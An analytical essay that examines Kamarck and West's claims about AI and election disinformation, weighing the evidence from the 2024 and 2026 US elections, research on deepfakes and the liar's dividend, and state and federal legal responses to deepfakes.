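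On the same stage, West said that in a polarised country, people who apply the common-sense standard may decide they can well imagine Trump, or Harris, saying such a thing. Others share material they know is false because it embarrasses the other side. Kamarck agreed that polarisation and disinformation feed each other and repeated that people have to stop and think. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), however, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that seeing a politician do something bad can leave a negative feeling even in viewers who know the scene is synthetic.

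Some of Kamarck's own examples show how hard false claims can be to spot. At the launch, she said that the anti-vaccine film *Died Suddenly* had featured Damar Hamlin, the football player who suffered a cardiac arrest on the field, but the film came out in November 2022 and Hamlin collapsed in January 2023. To teach people how to spot a deepfake, she said that a photograph of Princess Catherine had shown her with seven fingers. The princess had edited a real family photograph, and the most obvious flaw was in her daughter's sleeve. In Maryland, Kamarck said that about 10,000 people had died from taking hydroxychloroquine for Covid, a figure that resembles an estimate in a study its journal retracted in 2024. These are ordinary slips in live talks, not disinformation, but they all sound plausible, so only checking a source would catch them.

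Chatbots make some of that checking easier. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, with follow-ups in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A voter could therefore get good help from a chatbot in checking the bamboo ballots claim, but little in checking a forged recording. Few voters seem to ask chatbots about elections. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

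### The cost of general suspicion

Habitually doubting whatever sounds outrageous can protect guilty politicians, because real scandals are often outrageous too. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this protection the "liar's dividend". *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five studies with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal from a text or a video. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake and said that nobody can know what is true these days.

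The lie worked when people read about the scandal in text. In one study, 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false denial. Lying also helped politicians more than apologising or staying silent, and it worked even on supporters of the other party. The researchers mostly found no benefit when people saw the scandal on video. But they ran these tests before convincing AI video became common, and their latest study suggested that denials may become more effective as people learn about deepfakes. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios in 2026 that such denials worried him more than people falling for fakes.

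There is also evidence that people already doubt too much. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis that combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, but they erred more often by disbelieving true stories than by believing false ones. In that case, Kamarck's advice would do more good if it also told people when to believe something. She partly does this by urging officials and local leaders to publish accurate information, and gives the example of Black churches that helped raise Covid vaccination rates.

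At the launch, a questioner from the Australian embassy asked how well digital literacy programmes work. "We don't know that yet," Kamarck answered, adding that it was all too new. Some evidence already existed. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues had tested Facebook's short tips for spotting false news and found they improved Americans' ability to separate false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5%. The tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline, but more for the false ones, and they had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

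Longer teaching has since worked better. In a trial published in 2025, Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues gave a four-month course to schoolchildren in Bihar, India, in an experiment with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. The students who took the course became better at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still there four months later. They also got better at judging political stories, although the course had dealt with health, and their parents improved too. This is the best evidence for Kamarck's faith in education, but it supports months of schooling more than a reminder to stop and think. The trial also didn't test whether students could detect a realistic deepfake.

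### The warnings and the 2024 election

The warnings about 2024 were mostly West's. Brookings' *AI will affect the 2024 elections* (2023) introduces a podcast in which he interviewed Kamarck. In Brookings' words rather than hers, it warns that AI blurs the line between real and fake content and that a close election made the problem urgent. At the book launch, West called 2024 "a perfect storm". He thought the election might come down to 20,000 votes in a handful of states, and that disinformation could sway the last 5% to 10% of voters who were still undecided. Kamarck said that a false story can make all the difference in a very close election if just enough people think it is probably true, and she credited West with the point.

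The election was not that close. Harris's most direct way to win was to carry Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which she lost by about 230,000 votes in total. At least 115,000 people would have had to switch their votes to her, in the right proportions across the three states. Disinformation could still have influenced many voters over several years, but a last-minute fake would have needed a far larger effect than West had in mind to change the result.

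In 2018, Kamarck forecast a forgery 48 hours before a vote, and the closest match came in Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 election, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both immediately denied it, but the country's pre-election silence limited coverage, and his party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, since polls had already pointed to a close race. In January 2024, a robocall in New Hampshire imitated Biden's voice and told Democrats to skip the primary and save their votes for November. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) concludes that the robocall had limited impact. The call would also have failed Kamarck's test, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

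Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and concluded that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. They argue that AI fakes must clear three hurdles to change an election. AI must increase false material more than reliable material, voters must notice the fakes among everything else they see, and the fakes must then persuade them. They think the second hurdle is the highest and the third is also high. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Most false stories reach people who are already looking for them, so a larger supply changes little. Simon and Altay think politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI.

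This account partly agrees with the book. Jones's shop is evidence of demand, since people paid to belong to an audience for his stories. But if demand is the limit, cheaper production matters less than West suggested. The argument from advertising is also less secure for chatbots, which have changed opinions much more than advertising has in experiments where people agreed to talk to them.

The evidence that AI deception was limited in the 2024 elections also has gaps. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the American general election, but stresses how little data researchers have. Many of the known fakes were not meant to deceive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* includes the case of a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice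 to greet voters. In Indonesia, according to NPR (2024), a party had the late dictator Suharto endorse its candidates, which no viewer could have mistaken for a new recording. Warnings about deepfakes may also have limited the deception. One expert told PolitiFact that public attention had mattered, since platforms began to label AI content and lawmakers passed new rules.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were a much larger test of AI in campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, from May, counted 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Both counts are too low, because many states do not require labels. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million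 promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter that is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the advertisements.

A multiple of 3,000 implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024 on AI advertisements of the kind that Poynter counted. The 2024 election is therefore weak evidence of what AI advertising can do when campaigns spend heavily on it. But these totals include much more than deepfakes. Wesleyan's researchers counted any advertisement with AI visuals, and 48% of those on the May list carried a notice that AI had helped make them.

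James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets, but he won. According to PolitiFact, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six videos with AI-generated content mocking him within several days. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) states its conclusion in its title, and Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Republicans relied most on these advertisements and lost badly, with Democrats winning both chambers of Congress. This result rules out a large advantage from the advertisements but not a small one, because Republicans were facing a national swing and nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the videos.

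Campaigns may get better at this. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that AI companies gathered data during the campaign that will help them target future ads at very narrow audiences. Using personal information produced only a small gain in the chatbot experiments, so better targeting may disappoint the campaigns that pay for it. More realistic fakes seem the bigger concern, especially since Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users (The Express Tribune, 2026).

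Kamarck seems not to have commented publicly on the 2026 deepfakes, but her view that rumours depend on the people who spread them fits what happened to claims of fraud that November. Jared Holt, who tracked the claims for Open Measures' *After the Vote*, saw thousands of accounts present power cuts and machine errors on election day as deliberate attacks on Republican voters. The claims faded quickly after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Trump later posted that the elections had not been honest, but those posts did not revive the rumours on any scale, and some of his supporters complained that he would do nothing about it.

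## What rules Kamarck proposes, and who should enforce them

No regulator stopped the fraud rumours of November 2026, which faded after Trump accepted the results. Kamarck already expected little from regulators in her 2018 Brookings essay, for four reasons. The first is a belief that cyberspace lies beyond the law, which the internet theorist John Perry Barlow proclaimed at the World Economic Forum in 1996. The second is the view that regulation holds back progress. She traces this to the Clinton administration, where Ira Magaziner led internet policy and left most problems to civil society, contracts and the market. The third is that lawmakers tend to be older, did not grow up with the technology and lack the expertise to regulate it. The fourth is that rules about political speech conflict with the American free speech tradition. She cites West's warning that strict rules for platforms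 in open societies can encourage authoritarian governments to censor more.

Kamarck worked in Clinton's White House until 1997, so her colleagues helped create the second obstacle. Part of that obstacle, Section 230, is still law and protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It is in the telecommunications act that Clinton signed in February 1996 and that Barlow was protesting against. Kamarck does not discuss Section 230 in the essay, but it limits what she later proposed.

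### Parties before regulators

Kamarck calls her seven remedies a "short and somewhat unsatisfactory list". Three are jobs for government: regulation, protecting the vote count and intelligence work. On regulation, she considers a proposal by Claire Finkelstein of the University of Pennsylvania to require federal licences for foreign accounts that spend more than a set amount on promotion. Kamarck objects that foreign operators would pose as Americans, and regulators would have to work out which accounts were foreign. She adds that the Americans who attended rallies advertised by Russians were exercising their own freedom of speech. She describes the danger to the vote count but proposes no defence.

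She wants intelligence agencies to devote the same resources to hostile actors online as they do to nuclear proliferation. For citizens, she recommends news literacy courses like those at Stony Brook University in New York. Americans already distrust advertisements and check *Consumer Reports* before a big purchase, and she hopes they will learn to treat news the same way.

The other three remedies fall mainly to parties and campaigns. Kamarck wants campaigns to keep people in the system, and criticises Clinton's campaign manager, Robby Mook, for trusting algorithms over experienced field staff. With more organisers in Wayne County, the campaign might have heard the hostile messages and answered them. She also thinks people detect false stories better than software does, and points to NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the 4,500 websites that account for 98% of online engagement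 in the United States.

Kamarck gives political parties a leading role because they outlast campaigns. A campaign is short of money and ends on election day, so it has little reason to invest in security. A party has to fight the next election too, and can supply its state branches with protective technology. But campaign staff are the first to notice trouble, because they know what their candidate has said and which voters are getting strange messages.

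In August 2018 Kamarck and Donna Brazile, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, submitted a resolution to the committee together with its North Carolina members. It urged candidates to tell the public about attacks on the electoral process as soon as possible, unless doing so would interfere with an investigation. In *Protecting democracy requires action from all of us*, published in The Hill, they argued that law enforcement is too slow and that only campaigns can respond in real time. Their model was Tom Downey, who played George W. Bush in Al Gore's debate rehearsals in 2000. When a briefing book from the Bush campaign arrived in his mail, Downey alerted the FBI and told the press, and Gore's team replaced him.

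The party secretary's report, Democrats Abroad's *Post August 2018 DNC Meeting Summary* (2018), records 33 approved resolutions without naming them, so it is unclear whether this one passed. The idea came up again the next year, when the association of state Democratic committees, ASDC (2019), called for a party-wide commitment to report illicit activity to the authorities, the national party and the social media platforms. Telling the platforms is a useful addition, since they can remove the accounts.

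Kamarck also suggested penalties. Parties could withhold money from candidates who do nothing while false stories spread about their opponents, or the law could make it a crime not to report dirty tricks publicly. The second would be hard to enforce. Downey had a stolen document in his hands, but a campaign that sees a burst of hostile posts about its opponent may not know whether they come from Russia, an advertiser or sincere voters. A prosecutor would have to prove that the campaign knew the posts were a dirty trick. Staff might respond by avoiding finding out where posts came from, or by publicising every rumour they came across.

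Party discipline also works only if the party disapproves of the tactic. Kamarck was thinking mostly of foreign attacks, but in the 2026 midterms most AI advertisements came from one party's allies. Many were openly labelled. Even so, a party is unlikely to punish a candidate for benefiting from methods its own allies are paying for.

### What she added in 2024

By the launch of *Lies that Kill*, Kamarck was proposing more government action. According to the Brookings transcript, she said that the country does not need many new laws specific to AI, because existing law already forbids people to harm or defame others and only has to be applied to the internet. She wanted to cut off the profits from disinformation, make social media companies register users under their real names, and fine the makers of deepfakes. Agencies could track abuses, and the government could require independent audits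 and hold companies responsible for the damage they do. She also called for international agreements, because much of the material aimed at Americans comes from abroad. She expected all this to take years of litigation, so she emphasized educating citizens in the meantime.

West had in mind laws including libel, defamation and consumer fraud, the last of which might cover people who sell products with blatant lies. He thought enforcement was the weak point because prosecutors' offices are organised for traditional crime and often lack people who can trace a digital rumour and turn it into evidence. West also said people exaggerate the free-speech objection, since courts have spent decades deciding which harmful speech the law can punish. Kamarck had treated that objection as a serious barrier in 2018.

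She did not say what the audits would examine or who would conduct them. Her proposal on company liability also fits poorly with her reliance on existing law, because Congress would have to change an existing law, Section 230, to make platforms liable for most of what their users post. It is less clear that Section 230 protects a company from liability for what its own chatbot produces.

### Real names

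Kamarck described real-name registration as perhaps one of the easiest ways to remove the profit from disinformation. It would have made no difference in her main example, because Alex Jones broadcast and sold supplements under his own name. It would do more about threats, such as the posts she mentioned that call for killing a member of Congress. Police can already obtain a platform's records in such cases, but these may lead only to a throwaway email address.

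American law also protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court accepted that the state could fight fraud and libel, but not by banning all anonymous campaign literature, including honest leaflets. A real-name rule for social media would affect far more speech than Ohio's law did.

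Kamarck left open whether everyone would see the name or only the platform would hold it. The private version is easier to defend, but South Korea's experience with it was discouraging. Starting in 2007, the country required large websites to verify commenters' identities. By the regulator's estimate, the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year.

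Kamarck's objection to licensing foreign accounts also applies to a real-name rule. Operatives who pose as Americans can register under American names, and Mueller's indictment accused the Internet Research Agency's staff of using Americans' stolen identities to open payment accounts. A real-name rule would therefore burden ordinary users more than professional operatives.

### Fines for deepfakes

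To show how states could make disinformation costly, Kamarck said that Minnesota can fine someone $10,000 for a deepfake that puts a person's head on a nude body, which she said happens to women politicians all the time. She mixed up two offences that the state created in the same 2023 act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*.

| | Election deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
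| What the 2023 act forbade | Spreading one without the person's consent, within 90 days of an election, to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Intentionally spreading one without the person's consent |
| Usual maximum penalty | 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine | The penalty for a gross misdemeanour |
| Higher maximum | Five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years | Three years and $5,000 if, for example, the offender posts it on a website or wants to profit |

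The $10,000 fine applies to repeat election offenders. For sexual deepfakes, a lawsuit is the stronger financial threat, because the victim can win a civil penalty of up to $100,000 plus any profit the offender made. This serves Kamarck's aim of removing the profit better than a fine does.

Minnesota's amended election law, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, also makes a convicted candidate for state or local office forfeit the nomination or the office. This should deter candidates far more than a $1,000 fine would, but it doesn't affect an outside group with millions to spend. Candidates can ask a court to stop a deepfake, but one released 48 hours before the vote would leave little time for a hearing.

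Minnesota's election law still stood in February 2026, but no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published an AI video in which Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for the law, shared Musk's post. She and Kohls then sued to block the law.

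In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court that Kohls could not sue because a labelled parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue because a reasonable person might believe the unlabelled version, and there was evidence that a governor and a senator had found it realistic. But she had waited more than 16 months, so the court refused to suspend the law. Passing on a video without its label may therefore be a crime even if its maker posted it lawfully. X has also challenged the law. According to FindLaw, a judge ruled in December 2025 that the company lacked standing for the part of its challenge based on Section 230, but the dispute was not over.

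Elsewhere, states have lost in court on free speech grounds. Hawaii had banned the reckless distribution of deceptive AI election advertisements in election years unless they carried a prominent disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park overturned the law in January after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued. Defamation and fraud laws usually require actual harm, but Hawaii's law punished the mere risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects. Park also found that the state had not ruled out less restrictive options, such as answering false claims, teaching voters to recognise them and enforcing existing laws. The state's expert replied that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections and that education would need more resources than a ban. Park rejected the extra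 expense as a reason to restrict speech.

The Hawaii ruling puts Kamarck's proposals in conflict, because stronger evidence that education and existing law work makes it harder for a state to justify fines for election deepfakes.

Montana's case involved cruder fakes. A political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three candidates complained. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a federal court accepted in September 2026 that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found the state's deepfake law too broad. The court's injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that both could keep using AI-generated advertisements in that year's election.

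California had lost earlier, in October 2024, when Judge John Mendez blocked a law that let anyone sue for damages over election deepfakes. Fortune (2024) quotes him calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that he then struck down a second law, which would have made platforms remove political deepfakes flagged by users. Mendez relied on Section 230 in that case, so a better-drafted speech rule would not have saved the law.

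Laws against sexual deepfakes have done better so far. In May 2026 Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the use of AI to make nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued days before the ban took effect. In a preliminary decision, a judge refused to block the ban, finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI's delay counted against the company. The ban goes further than the fines Kamarck described, because it also applies to the companies that supply the tools. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48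 hours of a request.

Kamarck's case for fines is therefore strongest for the nude images she described, which clearly injure an identifiable victim, and much weaker for political forgeries. These newer laws are also a reason to doubt that AI needs little legislation of its own.

### Existing law and authors abroad

In 2022 American courts used existing law to order Alex Jones to pay the Sandy Hook families nearly $1.5 billion for defamation and related wrongs, but that was ten years after the shooting, and the families have struggled to collect. The Federal Communications Commission acted faster against the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Biden. Within the year it fined Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million for faking the caller's number, and it needed no AI law to do so. Prosecutors charged Kramer under the state's election laws, but a jury acquitted him of all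 criminal charges in 2025.

Both men were Americans whose names were known. At the book launch, an economist asked whether anyone outside government could trace anonymous authors well enough to sue them. West said yes, and gave Pizzagate and the Springfield rumour as examples. But his account traces Pizzagate only to anonymous 4chan users, so it doesn't identify anyone who could be sued for libel.

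Even when the people behind disinformation are identified, American courts may be unable to hold them accountable. Mueller charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's work, and none of them has stood trial. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee, which represents Kamarck's own party, used existing law to sue Russia over the committee's stolen emails. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because American law generally gives foreign governments immunity from such suits. *Disinformation on Trial*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, proposes a new right for victims to sue over foreign disinformation, modelled on antiterrorism laws. Victims might then win more cases, but they would still have to collect any damages they were awarded.

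This makes Kamarck's call for international agreements more important than her brief mention of it suggests. Kamarck and West's book, according to its publisher's summary, proposes negotiating with countries that harbour people who spread disinformation. That could work against websites run for profit in a friendly country, whose government has little reason to protect them. It is less likely to work with Russia, whose government would have to agree to stop its own operations.

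### Calls for a new agency and a federal law

Kamarck appears to have made no general proposal for federal AI regulation. Her ideas concern elections and information, not the licensing or testing of advanced models. Other Brookings authors have wanted much more regulation.

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called for a new federal regulator. He agreed that existing laws apply to AI but said they were written for an industrial economy. The Federal Trade Commission's main statute, for instance, dates from 1914. He also argued that separate action by each existing agency does not amount to a national policy. He wanted a specialised agency with well-paid experts, which would address lawmakers' lack of expertise and the low pay of government specialists, two problems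 Kamarck has described.

Kamarck and Wheeler disagree less than it first appears. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Wheeler would also use existing law against "old-fashioned abuses" such as scams and discrimination in hiring. But he groups disinformation with privacy violations and other online harms that government has never controlled effectively, while Kamarck treats an online lie as an old offence in a new place. The rulings on state deepfake laws suggest that Wheeler is right that existing law leaves a gap, but the First Amendment would also limit a new agency.

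Wheeler proposed that the agency identify a problem and set a deadline for experts from industry, civil society and government to draft a code of conduct. The agency would then approve or amend the code and enforce it. Financial regulators already use a similar arrangement for stockbrokers. Wheeler was wary of licensing AI companies because licences can protect the firms that hold them from new competitors.

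Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, accept licensing and would require a federal licence for every frontier model, meaning the most advanced AI systems. Approved independent auditors would check the models against standards set by a neutral technical agency, and approval would become automatic after a fixed time to prevent delays. Companies that seriously broke the rules would face criminal and civil penalties. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, but not election disinformation, so it would supplement Kamarck's proposals rather than replace them. Unlike Kamarck's proposals, it also specifies who would audit the models and what the auditors would look for.

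Congress had not passed a general AI law by December 2026, and the main federal commitments on advanced AI were voluntary. Beier and MacCarthy describe a bipartisan House draft that would require outside audits, and an Illinois law that already does. The administration sent Congress its own recommendations in March. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas they cover, including child protection, free speech and overriding some state laws with federal law.

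These recommendations would allow some parts of Kamarck's 2024 programme and block others. According to Mayer Brown (2026), states could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. But they could not penalise AI developers for other people's illegal use of their models, or restrict people from using AI to do things that would be legal without it. The second limit might threaten some election deepfake laws, since a campaign can often legally alter a photograph by hand. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asks Congress to stop federal agencies from pressing technology companies to remove or change content for partisan reasons. Agencies could still track abuses, as Kamarck wants, but they would have to be careful about what they asked platforms to do in response.
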